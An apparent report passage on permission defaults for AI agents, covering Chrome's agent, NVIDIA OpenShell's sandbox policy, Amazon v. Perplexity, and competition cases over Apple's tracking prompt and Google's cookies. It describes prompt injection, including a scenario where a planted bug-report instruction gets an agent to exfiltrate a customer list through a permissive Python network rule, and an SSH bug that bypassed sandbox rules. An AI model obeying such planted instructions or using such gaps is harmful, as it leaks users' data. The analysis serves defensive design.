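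The last item relies partly on a model to recognise consequential actions, and the model can make mistakes, whereas a fixed list gives the same result every time. Asking only when an action is consequential does fit the lesson from notifications.

The lists of origins reduce leaks between sites but don't eliminate them. A task that involves both the user's email and a public forum carries the same risk that the order database and the bug report posed for the web shop's agent. Both sites are relevant to the task, so preventing a leak would depend on the critic detecting that a particular post wasn't what the user wanted.

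Google had also built only part of this design when Parker described it. The first version lacked the separate read-only list and tracked only the origins the agent could both read and act on. Parker gave no date for the full version and no figures for how often attacks succeed. A year later, in late 2026, his account is better evidence of what Google set out to build than of how well Chrome's agent resists attack. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

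OpenAI's agent mode for ChatGPT instead has the model control a remote browser. That browser doesn't start out signed in to the accounts open in the user's own browser, so a manipulated agent should have less to steal, at least until the user signs in to something. In both products, the vendor makes most of the decisions. When Michael and Roesner tried agent mode in the early summer of 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. Chrome gives users more chances to intervene, but Parker doesn't describe any setting for changing the agent's rules site by site, as users can for the camera.

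### Is a sandboxed agent like a browser tab?

NVIDIA describes OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes, as the "browser tab" model applied to agents. Sessions are separate, and the runtime checks permissions before an agent acts.

The comparison with browsers is partly accurate. Software outside the agent enforces the rules of an OpenShell sandbox, so the agent shouldn't be able to change them, just as a web page can't change the browser's rules. A bad page usually can't damage a laptop, and a crashed or compromised agent should likewise do little damage to the computer.

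But the comparison leaves out the same-origin policy, which keeps the bank's data separate from the gossip site's data in a browser. A sandbox isolates the whole agent, and inside it the agent may hold customer records, a bug report and text from a stranger's web page in the same context. Running ten agents in ten sandboxes keeps the agents apart, but it doesn't separate the sources that any one of them has read.

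Adding that separation without making the agent useless would be hard, because people use agents largely to carry information from one place to another, something tabs are designed to prevent. A tab can display a bank statement without access to the next tab, but an agent that books a trip has to take dates from a calendar, compare them with flights and send the result to a colleague.

By NVIDIA's own description, data can leave the sandbox when the policy explicitly permits it. The policy's rules can specify the program, destination, method and path of a request. But if the agent's job includes posting in public, the policy has to permit that too. NVIDIA says that an agent can't leak credentials or private data "even if compromised". That claim is too strong for any agent that can both read private data and write somewhere an attacker can read.

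Chrome's lists of origins are a closer equivalent of the browser's old protection, because they restrict which sites' data can mix during a task. Under the same-origin policy, however, a bank decides whether another site's scripts may read its data, but it isn't consulted when an agent opens its pages as the user.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court because it wants AI agents to get its permission before using its site. The case concerns Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025 with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for users. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

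Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to every site it visits. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon said it couldn't tell the Assistant from a human shopper. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), sent to Perplexity in October 2025, accused the company of intruding covertly. Amazon sued the following month.

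Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The main issue was whether the customer's permission was enough. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The appeals court soon suspended the injunction.

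On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the injunction. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three-judge panel that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn customers who used the Assistant into criminals.

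Amazon had argued that agents created security risks, which would be a better reason to exclude them than protecting its own sales. The panel found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert raised involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Prompt injection is a problem for all shopping agents, but Amazon hadn't shown enough of a threat to its own store to justify an injunction.

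Smith stressed that the panel was deciding only what "access" means under these laws and on these facts, and that a company with more control over its agent might be treated differently. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong, according to a summary by the legal news service MLex (2026). Owners do know their own systems well, and a shop that can recognise agents could apply extra checks to their orders. But Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. The court turned Amazon down on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

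Amazon then turned to its contracts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, a day after it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", which customers had agreed to. A customer who authorises an agent may therefore be breaking their own agreement with Amazon.

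The user's authority over the agent also depends on the browser maker. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant as the user's tool, but users can direct it only through the controls Perplexity provides. Chen (2026) reported in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* that on 30 November Perplexity faced a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works. If the claim is right, some users thought they had withheld a permission when they hadn't.

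Perplexity's choice about whether its agent identifies itself matters to Amazon in a similar way. A shop can easily turn away agents that identify themselves, but it has to detect the others from their behaviour and risks blocking human customers by mistake. If Amazon wins on its contract claims, browser makers may have to identify their agents by default, and websites would in practice be able to block agents that their customers have chosen. If Amazon loses, it can still try to block agents, as it did with Muse, but browser makers will have less reason to help.

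## Apple's tracking prompt and Google's cookie plan before competition authorities

Amazon gave security as a reason for shutting out Perplexity's agent, but it also has its own agents to promote. European competition authorities have spent years on two advertising cases with a similar mix of motives. Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people, and Google planned to remove the cookies that advertisers use to follow people around the web. Apple kept its default with changes, but Google's never took effect.

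### What Apple's prompt does

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, the IDFA, which lets different companies recognise the same device. If someone sees a shoe advert in a game and later buys the shoes in a shop's app, the advertiser can use the identifier to connect the two events. Apps could once read the identifier unless the user had switched it off in the settings. In April 2021 Apple reversed that default with App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which requires apps to ask permission, in a prompt mostly written by Apple, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites.

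If the user refuses, the app doesn't get the identifier, but it still works and can still choose adverts based on what the user does inside it. Apps can usually show the prompt only once, so a refusal lasts until the user changes it in the settings. The rule is a default that users can change, but developers must follow it. Apple can suspend or ban an app that shares data for tracking without this consent, according to *Décision n° 25-D-02 du 31 mars 2025* (2025), the full ruling by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

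Apple also sells adverts, mainly in its App Store, and targets them with data from its own services. It doesn't use the IDFA or combine its data with other companies', so it doesn't show the ATT prompt for its own advertising. Apple didn't ask users for permission to personalise these adverts until iOS 15, in September 2021, when it added a separate "Personalized Ads" prompt. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, later fined it for not asking sooner.

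### How many people agree, and what it cost

Publishers told the French authority that between 35% and 47% of users accepted the ATT prompt in 2022, though one magazine group reported only 14%. Apple put the average at 50% to 60%. PPC Land's *Apple faces four-month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gave an industry average of 38% for the first quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier, and cited rates of 11% to 15% soon after launch. These sources cover different apps and may count users differently, so the increase since 2021 is probably smaller than it looks.

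By comparison, 65% to 83% of users accepted publishers' own consent pop-ups. Apple argued that any harm to publishers came from users' choices, while the French authority blamed Apple's rules. The gap in acceptance rates can't show which of them is right, because publishers design their pop-ups to get a yes. Their acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of what people would choose if nobody steered them.

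Some of the loss clearly came from the rules. European privacy law requires publishers to give users certain information when asking for consent, and Apple's prompt had no room for it, so publishers had to show a second pop-up for the same purpose. Users could refuse with a single answer but had to agree twice to consent. If half of users accept the first request and three-quarters of those accept the second, only 37.5% consent. The Daily Mail's publisher reported that the share of users whose identifier it could read fell from 68% to 33% in May and June 2021.

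The advertising company Criteo showed 61% fewer adverts in iPhone and iPad apps in August 2021 than in February, while the number it showed on Android rose by 5%. A general fall in advertising is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although Criteo had an interest in the case. The Autorité de la concurrence also cited research by Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) on online retailers. Those that relied most on Meta's adverts to find customers lost 39.4% of their revenue, mainly because they gained fewer new customers. This figure does not apply to the average retailer.

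Users don't seem to have paid much more for apps because of ATT. PPC Land reports that Reinhold Kesler's four-year study, which used apps in Google's store as a control group, found that ATT raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000.

### The French and Italian fines

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans abuse of a dominant position, and the equivalent French law. Article 102(a) covers unfair trading conditions. The authority had to show that Apple imposed such conditions, that they were unfair, and that they harmed Apple's business partners, consumers or other companies. It judged fairness by whether the conditions were necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. In principle, the dominant company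 has to prove that they were.

Apple argued that people didn't realise how much companies tracked them and that existing rules gave them too little control. It also said that a short, standard prompt reduced consent fatigue and that a less restrictive measure would not achieve the same result.

The Autorité de la concurrence accepted Apple's objective, which its summary of the case, *Targeted advertising*, calls "not at its core problematic". The authority's best argument against the method came from the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, which described the double request as "an unnecessary and artificial complexity". The CNIL thought a small change to the prompt would let publishers collect legally valid consent in one step, with no loss of protection. Its view that the second request protected nobody carries a lot of weight, because a privacy regulator has no obvious reason to favour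 advertisers.

The argument about Apple's own advertising is less clear-cut. Apple asked users once for permission to use their data itself, while publishers had to ask twice. It's reasonable for people to mind more when dozens of firms exchange information about them than when one firm uses its own. But the Autorité de la concurrence thought that a single company combining its own data wasn't always less of a risk. Apple replied that it doesn't combine data across its ecosystem, and the authority pointed out that an Apple account still reliably identifies its owner across several devices. By Apple's estimate, only about 20% of users accepted its Personalized Ads prompt, fewer than accepted ATT. The two prompts appear in different situations, but this is some evidence that people don't regard tracking by a single company as harmless.

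The French authority ordered Apple only to publish a summary of the ruling and didn't require specific changes to the prompt, but it warned Apple to correct the problems if it kept ATT. According to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a procedural point in April 2026 but had not yet decided the merits of Apple's appeal.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced a fine of about €98.6 million in December 2025, also under Article 102. It too objected to the double request and said Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step. Its *Executive Summary* adds that the decision doesn't "in any way challenge" Apple's freedom to protect privacy beyond what the law requires.

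Italy's authority also found that Apple gained from the rules through its own advertising and higher App Store commissions. Apple's advertising could gain because it didn't depend on the identifier. The gain in commissions is plausible because Apple often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. Kesler's result suggests that few apps switched to upfront prices, though Apple also earns commissions on subscriptions and purchases inside apps. Apple said it would appeal, as TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025) reported.

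### A new prompt for Germany and Poland

In a preliminary view in February 2025, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, suggested that Apple's rules might amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing, where a platform owner gives its own products better terms than it gives rivals. It relied on Article 102 and on Section 19a, a German provision for the largest digital companies.

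In the German investigators' view, the wording and layout of the ATT prompt, with its warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", steered users towards refusing, while Apple's own prompt used the phrase "personalised advertising" and steered them towards agreeing. But Apple's prompt had a 20% acceptance rate, so if it did steer users towards agreeing, it wasn't very effective.

The case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments from Apple. The authority imposed no fine and did not find that Apple had broken the law. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a press release from one of the industry associations that complained, overstates the result by describing the rules as "found to be in breach of antitrust law". Apple rejected the authority's assessment and told Reuters that the existing prompt was clear and effective (*Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*).

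PPC Land sets out the main changes:

- Apple will remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and align the wording and order of the options more closely with its own prompt.
- A publisher will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why it wants the data, instead of one or two sentences.
- It can combine Apple's request with the one required by privacy law, so that a single answer covers both.
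- If it keeps the requests separate but links them, it can show Apple's prompt again after 12 months to users who agreed to the privacy request.

Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make these changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026. An independent trustee will monitor the changes for seven years.

The single request addresses the CNIL's criticism. The 4,000 characters may work less well, because few people will read a page of text before opening an app, and a long appeal from the publisher could make the question hard to find. Andreas Mundt, the German authority's president, said that raising consent rates was "expressly not our aim". *Apple forced to restructure ATT*, an analysis on the trade blog Mobile Dev Memo, nevertheless expects the rates to rise noticeably.

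The German commitments cover users in Germany, but Apple told Reuters that the changes would apply in almost all EU countries. Poland's authority accepted similar commitments on 19 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority investigation into Apple over alleged abuse of a dominant position*. Apple will use neutral notices there too and appoint an independent liaison officer for publishers' complaints, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026). In Britain, a former antitrust director has brought a $2.7 billion class action over the prompt, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026).

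In November 2025, Apple warned that "intense pressure could force us to withdraw this feature" in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Polish Antitrust Probe Over App Tracking Transparency* (2025). It kept the feature but changed the wording. The authorities had objected to how Apple required permission and to the easier terms for its own advertising, but none had asked it to stop requiring permission.

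### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. A third-party cookie belongs to a company that does not run the site, often an advertising firm. That company can use the cookie to recognise the same browser on many sites. Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since March 2020. Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome would drop them within two years and offer replacements called the Privacy Sandbox. With one of these, Topics, the browser worked out a few of a person's interests and shared them with advertisers without listing the sites the person had visited.

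Google runs the largest online advertising business and the most popular browser. Without cookies, its rivals would lose much of their information about users, while Google would still have data from people signed in to Search and YouTube. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. It was concerned that Google would restrict tracking by others while remaining able to track users itself, that Google would design the new tools to favour its own advertising services, and that Chrome users would have too little say in how companies used their data.

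In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Google promised not to favour its own advertising business when designing the tools, and not to use people's Chrome histories to target adverts once the cookies were gone. Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, a period the CMA could extend to 120. The CMA could reopen the case during that time if it still had concerns, which gave it something close to a veto over the removal.

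| Date of announcement | Google's plan for third-party cookies |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them within two years |
| June 2021 | Remove them by late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Begin removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Begin removing them in early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep them, and ask users to make a choice |
| April 2025 | Keep them, with no new prompt |

In October 2025 the CMA released Google from its commitments because Google no longer planned the change that had caused the concerns. Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox tools the same month.

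The review was one cause of the delays. In April 2024 Google said that the CMA needed time to examine test results, but it also cited disagreement among regulators, developers and the advertising industry. The replacement tools were unfinished for years, many advertising companies were reluctant to build on them, and publishers feared losing revenue. Google also earned money from adverts that used the cookies. In April 2025, days before Google abandoned the new prompt, a US court ruled that it had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market. The ruling must have made Google less willing to make another change that hurt its advertising rivals. It's impossible to say how much each cause contributed, and Google might have retreated without the CMA's review.

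The timing of the two reviews made a big difference to users. In March 2021 the French authority refused to suspend ATT while it investigated, so iPhone users had the protection throughout the next four years. Google had agreed to wait for the CMA, so Chrome users had to wait for protection too. When Google gave up its cookie plan, the competition problem disappeared and the CMA could properly close the case, although the privacy problem remained and the commitments didn't require Google to solve it. The UK's data protection regulator said it was disappointed when Google dropped the removal plan in 2024.

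### The same tests for an agent's default

These cases suggest how an authority might assess a default for AI agents. Suppose the vendor of a dominant desktop operating system ships an agent in a sandbox whose allowlist includes the vendor's own email, storage and code-hosting services but no competing ones. The vendor says it has checked its own services for security and can't vouch for anyone else's.

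Article 102 would apply only because the vendor is dominant. A small company could ship the same list without much legal risk. Gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act would have separate duties. An authority would also ask how firmly the vendor imposes the list. App developers couldn't opt out of Apple's ATT prompt. If a deployer can add a rival's storage service in one step, the restriction is milder, but the rival could still lose many customers because people tend to keep defaults.

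The vendor's most obvious difficulty would be justifying unequal treatment, since it has checked its own services and blocked the others without checking them. Treating services differently can be lawful if their risks really differ, but the vendor would need evidence, such as test results showing that a rival's service leaked data more often.

The rule might also fail a necessity test. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction telling the agent to upload a customer list. Blocking rival storage services doesn't prevent the theft if the attacker can open an account with the vendor's service, which is on the allowlist. Limiting the agent to the deployer's own accounts would do more to prevent the theft, and the vendor could apply that limit to every storage service.

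This would also be a less restrictive alternative, the point on which Apple lost in France and Italy. The vendor could publish its security requirements and admit any service that met them, holding its own services to the same requirements. Or it could block every service until the deployer chose one. Blocking every service treats rivals equally and is stricter than the original default, so equal treatment need not weaken protection. But it would add work during installation, and some deployers would probably respond by allowing everything.

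Proportionality depends on how much safety the remaining restriction adds and how much it harms rivals. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in one rival's service, blocking that service until its owner fixed the flaw would be easy to defend, but permanently blocking every competitor would be much harder to justify.

Even a sound objection could succeed too late to help rivals. French advertising associations complained about ATT in October 2020, six months before it launched, and the ruling came almost four and a half years after the complaint. An agent vendor could rewrite its allowlist many times in that time, and deployers might by then have moved their files to the services that worked from the start.

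## NVIDIA OpenShell: default sandbox rules from a chip maker

The allowlist in that example was invented, but NVIDIA ships a real one with OpenShell, the open-source software it launched in March 2026 for running agents in sandboxes. The list affects which agents work immediately after installation. According to NVIDIA's documentation, Anthropic's Claude Code worked immediately in the spring of 2026, but OpenAI's Codex didn't.

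### How OpenShell confines an agent

A developer can install OpenShell and start an agent with two commands. The second goes to the gateway, a program that stores policies and credentials and creates sandboxes. The gateway can run on the developer's laptop or on a company's servers. It sets up a container or a virtual machine and starts a supervisor, which applies the policy and then launches the agent with reduced privileges.

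According to NVIDIA's developer guide of June 2026, the supervisor uses Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, to block the agent's access to every file path that the policy doesn't list. The kernel checks whenever a program tries to open a file, so the agent can't get around the block by using a Python script instead of a text editor.

Programs also use system calls to have the kernel do things for them, such as starting a process or switching to another user. OpenShell blocks the dangerous calls with another kernel feature, seccomp, and runs the agent as an ordinary user, so the agent can't give itself an administrator's powers.

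Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet. Each network rule lists destinations and the programs that can connect to them. When a process in the sandbox opens a connection, the proxy checks which program file that process is running. It allows the connection only if a single rule lists both the program and the destination. For example, if Git is the only program listed for a site, the download tool curl can't connect to that site.

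The gateway also keeps the real access tokens. OpenShell can add a token to a request on its way out, so the agent can use the token without seeing it. A manipulated agent therefore can't leak the token, but it can still misuse the token in any way the policy permits.

In the June design, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox with the agent. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described the supervisor as running completely separately from the sandbox. This separation should make it harder for an agent that escapes its restrictions to tamper with the software enforcing them.

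### Who can change the rules

The gateway holds the policy outside the sandbox, so the agent can't edit it directly. People with access to the gateway can supply their own policy when they create a sandbox and change some of it later.

File and process rules are fixed for the life of the sandbox, so changing them means creating a new sandbox. Network rules can change while the agent works, as can the rules that redirect its model calls to a service the organisation has chosen. This is because a process can't remove a Landlock restriction once it has been applied, whereas the proxy can load a new list.

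A developer can therefore open up network access in the middle of a job. In NVIDIA's tutorial, one command replaces the policy on a running sandbox without a restart. It replaces the entire policy, so a developer who wants to add one site also has to copy the existing sections on files and processes into the new version.

On a laptop, the developer usually controls the gateway, so the policy is only a default. A company can instead run the gateway on shared servers and decide who may use it, which makes the same policy mandatory for everyone else. This works only if the gateway verifies who is sending it commands. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, gateways do not start unless someone has set up authentication.

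NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, which packages OpenShell with NVIDIA's Nemotron models for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw. When an agent in NemoClaw requests an unlisted site, the operator is prompted to allow or refuse the request, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. This is less disruptive than rewriting a policy, but it brings back approval fatigue.

### The default policy, rule by rule

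NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* set out the policy in full in March 2026. This default applied whenever someone created a sandbox without specifying a policy. The agent could read system folders, such as those for installed programs and configuration. It could write to its own sandbox folder, the temporary folder and its working folder.

The file rules used as much of Landlock as the computer's kernel supported. This "best effort" setting lets OpenShell run on more machines, but the same policy can give weaker protection on an older kernel, and a deployer may not notice.

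The network rules were more specific.

| Purpose | Destinations | Programs that could connect | Limits on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's API and four supporting services | Claude Code, Node.js | None |
| Fetching code | GitHub | Git | Clone and fetch only |
| NVIDIA's hosted models | NVIDIA's API | curl, Bash, OpenCode | None |
| Repository information | GitHub's API | Claude Code, GitHub's command-line tool | Read-only |
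| Python packages | PyPI, GitHub, GitHub's API and Python's download site | Python, pip, uv | None |
| VS Code editor | Microsoft's update and extension servers | curl, wget, VS Code's server | None |
| Cursor editor | Cursor's update and service addresses | curl, wget, Cursor's server | None |

The proxy refused everything else. Fetches and pushes both go to GitHub, so the proxy decrypted Git's connection to tell them apart. It allowed only the requests that Git uses to download code. Pushes failed because they need a different request.

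This policy would have worked fairly well for fixing the web shop's date bug, at least if the shop ran on Python. Claude Code could have fetched the repository, edited the date function and downloaded a missing package. It could not have read the developer's tax return unless the developer had put it in the sandbox. Submitting the fix would have required a policy change, which is a sensible point to involve a person. If the shop had been written in JavaScript, the policy would have needed changing sooner, because no rule covered npm, the main source of JavaScript packages.

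The Python package rule, like most of the others, let encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, so the proxy could check the program and the destination but not the request. Under this rule, Python could reach GitHub's API without the read-only limit that applied to Claude Code and GitHub's own tool.

Suppose a bug report contains a planted instruction telling the agent to run a short Python script that posts the customer list to the attacker's GitHub account, using an access token the attacker has included. As documented, the rules would have permitted that connection, even though they stopped the agent from pushing code. The attacker wouldn't need to steal any credentials. NVIDIA may have closed this gap since, but it shows how a rule for package downloads can undermine a stricter one for GitHub.

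Naming the program in a rule helps less than it seems to, because Python runs any script it is given. A rule that allows Python also allows the project's test suite and any code in a package the agent has just downloaded.

### Starting Claude Code and Codex with no custom policy

drew (2026), in *chore*, a change to OpenShell's community repository, added Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex to the standard sandbox image on 13 March. All three programs were therefore installed, but their network access differed.

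When a developer started Claude Code, it contacted Anthropic's API. The proxy found both the program and the address in the same rule and allowed the connection, so the agent received the model's first reply and could begin work.

If a developer started Codex with the same command, Codex couldn't reach its model. Codex runs on the user's machine but sends its requests to OpenAI's servers, and the proxy blocked them because no rule listed either the Codex program or OpenAI's addresses. Without a model to choose the next step, Codex couldn't do any work, even on files it had permission to edit. In its documentation, NVIDIA told Codex users to provide "a complete custom policy" that named both the program and the addresses.

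The March policy let OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many suppliers, reach NVIDIA's hosted models but not its own service at opencode.ai. The documentation may have lagged behind the software here, since drew listed eight network rules that same month, including one for OpenCode but still none for Codex.

NVIDIA published the same compatibility table in May. By June, NVIDIA's developer guide listed all three agents as alternatives in its start command, and Agent Security Index now lists Codex among the agents that OpenShell runs. Codex could always run with a custom policy, so neither source shows whether it still needs one. OpenShell has had many releases since the spring, so the table is good evidence of what early users encountered but much weaker evidence about the current version.

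### A tested starting point or a favour to some suppliers?

NVIDIA defines the default policy in a public repository and argues that this makes the baseline auditable, with a history of each sandbox's policy changes and a log of every refused connection. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone edit the policy and distribute the result. OpenAI or a Codex user could write the missing rule and offer it to the project.

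Leaving an agent out also isn't much evidence of bad intent. A policy that refuses everything by default has to list each permitted service, and the first version of such a list will always leave some out. NVIDIA had little to gain from making Codex harder to use, since OpenAI is one of the largest users of its chips, and some developers who hit the error would have abandoned OpenShell instead of Codex.

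But a default can favour a supplier without anybody intending it to. Suppose 10,000 developers try OpenShell, half wanting to use Claude Code and half Codex. If one in five of the Codex group switches after the first error, Claude Code ends up with 6,000 users and Codex with 4,000. These numbers are invented, and developers with a paid Codex subscription would probably persist. Still, only the Codex group had to write a policy, and they had to write it for unfamiliar software before they could find out whether they liked it.

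The rule for NVIDIA's own hosted models is harder to explain as an oversight. It let OpenCode, curl and Bash reach those models, while Anthropic's was the only competing model service with an entry. An innocent explanation is plausible, since NVIDIA knows its own service best and needed some model to test with. But if NVIDIA became dominant in agent sandboxes, a competition authority applying the tests used for Apple would ask about an entry like this. NVIDIA's position in AI chips wouldn't by itself establish dominance in sandboxes.

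NVIDIA could remove most of the problem by shipping a separate policy for each agent. The start command already specifies the agent, so OpenShell could load only the matching rules. NemoClaw already does something like this, with one baseline for OpenClaw and additional rules for another agent, Hermes. Separate policies would also be safer, because a Codex user doesn't need a connection to Anthropic.

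Soon after the launch, Ashley (2026) asked in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. In the case of the default policy, it could easily be both. An open licence lets anyone change a rule, but most people who install the software will keep the defaults. NVIDIA chooses those defaults, but its terms provide the software "AS IS" and leave the risk with the user.

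### Proving that a policy stays within a limit

A long-running agent may keep asking for more access, such as to one package site in the morning and another in the afternoon, and somebody has to decide whether each change is acceptable. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, a note from NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers, argues that this kind of review stops working at the scale at which agents operate. OpenShell's policy prover automates part of the review.

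An organisation first writes a ceiling, the most that any of its agents may do. Let P(r) mean that a proposed policy permits request r, and C(r) that the ceiling permits it. The prover then looks for a request that satisfies

P(r) and not C(r).

If no such request exists, the proposed policy stays within the ceiling. Otherwise, the organisation has an example of what the policy would wrongly allow. For example, a ceiling might let agents read from GitHub's API but not write to it. If a developer proposed the March Python rule, the prover could produce a request in which Python posts to that API, and the reviewer would see the gap described above.

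Ordinary testing could easily miss it. With 50 programs, 1,000 destinations and five types of request, there are 250,000 combinations, and the paths within each site multiply that number. Watson's note instead describes translating the policy into a logical formula and checking it with Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Engineers at Amazon Web Services had earlier used similar methods to check cloud access policies.

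If a company rejects every policy that fails this check, the ceiling becomes a mandatory limit, and developers can adjust their own policies beneath it. This is an attractive compromise because a person has to think hard about the ceiling only once, and routine changes within it no longer need a prompt.

In November, Raman (2026) explained in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an open language for writing access rules. One reason was that a program can always determine whether one Cedar policy permits something that another doesn't. Raman also hopes to add temporal policies, which can base decisions on earlier events. Such a policy could stop the web shop's agent from posting public comments once it has read customer records, which none of the rules in the March policy could do.

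A proof is only as good as the ceiling and the software that enforces the policy. A company that adopted the March default as its ceiling would get a clean result even though the Python gap remained. The prover also can't check whether the proxy works. The code history around drew's change records an early bug that gave unrestricted internet access to commands sent over SSH, the usual way for a user to enter the sandbox. OpenShell had started its SSH server before it set up the network restrictions, so they never applied to the server. Until developers fixed the bug by reversing the order, any policy that passes the proof would still have passed, even though those commands bypassed its network rules.

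### Free software and the hardware NVIDIA sells

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA released OpenShell 0.1.0 and launched the Open Agent Safety Platform. The platform combines software containment with independent hardware monitoring, according to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026). The hardware design, Sentry, works with NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (roughly, a network card with its own processor).

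If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the server, it could switch off any monitoring software there, but not a monitor running on a separate processor. NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That could stop a long data theft early, but it can't recall a short message that has already left. Sentry also has to detect the violation first, and it may not flag an agent that posts a customer list through a permitted connection.

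In October, NVIDIA published a recommended design for companies running many agents that combines OpenShell with BlueField-4, Sentry and NVIDIA's Vera processors. NVIDIA reports that the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading conventional processor, and that one rack can run over 11,000 agent environments at once. These figures are a reason to buy Vera for speed, but they don't show that it makes agents safer.

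OpenShell does not require any of this hardware. NVIDIA's June guide describes running it on Linux or a Mac with common tools such as Docker, and a gateway on a laptop applies the same kinds of rules as one in a data centre.

Still, NVIDIA has a clear commercial reason to give OpenShell away, since each company that adopts it may buy the processors and network cards in the recommended design. The result may be two levels of protection, with independent hardware monitoring only for those who can afford it. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) reports that Red Hat and Microsoft, which has its own execution containers for agents on Windows, have prepared templates to make deployment easier. But LeMagIT judged that the cost and management effort looked high.

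### Announced adoption and actual use

NVIDIA gave up some control on 10 November, when it donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that hosts much of the software used to run cloud services. *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) says that the organisations building OpenShell into their products will govern it. This should make it easier for another vendor to get a rule added to the default. Organisations that only use the software may have less say, and we can't tell from the donation who will write most of the code.

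CNCF (2026) accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, the foundation's entry level for experimental projects that users haven't yet widely tested in production. The level's name is unrelated to the sandboxes that enclose agents.

That label fits awkwardly with NVIDIA's account of how widely companies use OpenShell. Barkley said "hundreds" of organisations were using it and that it had received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. On 1 December, NVIDIA named ten American adopters: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. They range from a security company to makers of industrial and robotics software. Blanco (2026) had earlier reported in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* that Cadence, Slack and Gecko Robotics were adopting it for specific purposes.

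The list is good evidence that serious companies are interested in OpenShell but poor evidence of how many agents run under it, because a company can count as an adopter even if it uses the software in only one product. Barkley's "hundreds" has the same weakness, since an organisation counts once whether it has one test sandbox or 10,000 busy ones.

Even companies that deploy OpenShell may not use its default policy. Companies like Palantir and CrowdStrike have good reasons to write their own rules and security engineers who can do it. In the formula for incidents avoided, these adopters may raise m, the vendor's share of deployments, but have a low r, the share that keeps the default. Individual developers and small firms are the most likely to keep NVIDIA's rules, but they don't appear in press releases.

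People may find OpenShell through other companies. Canonical, which makes the Linux system Ubuntu, now packages it as a snap, a format designed for quick updates. Canonical's *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* promotes this as a way to combine current software with enterprise control. Both a fix for something like the SSH bug and a new mistake could reach Ubuntu users quickly through the snap.

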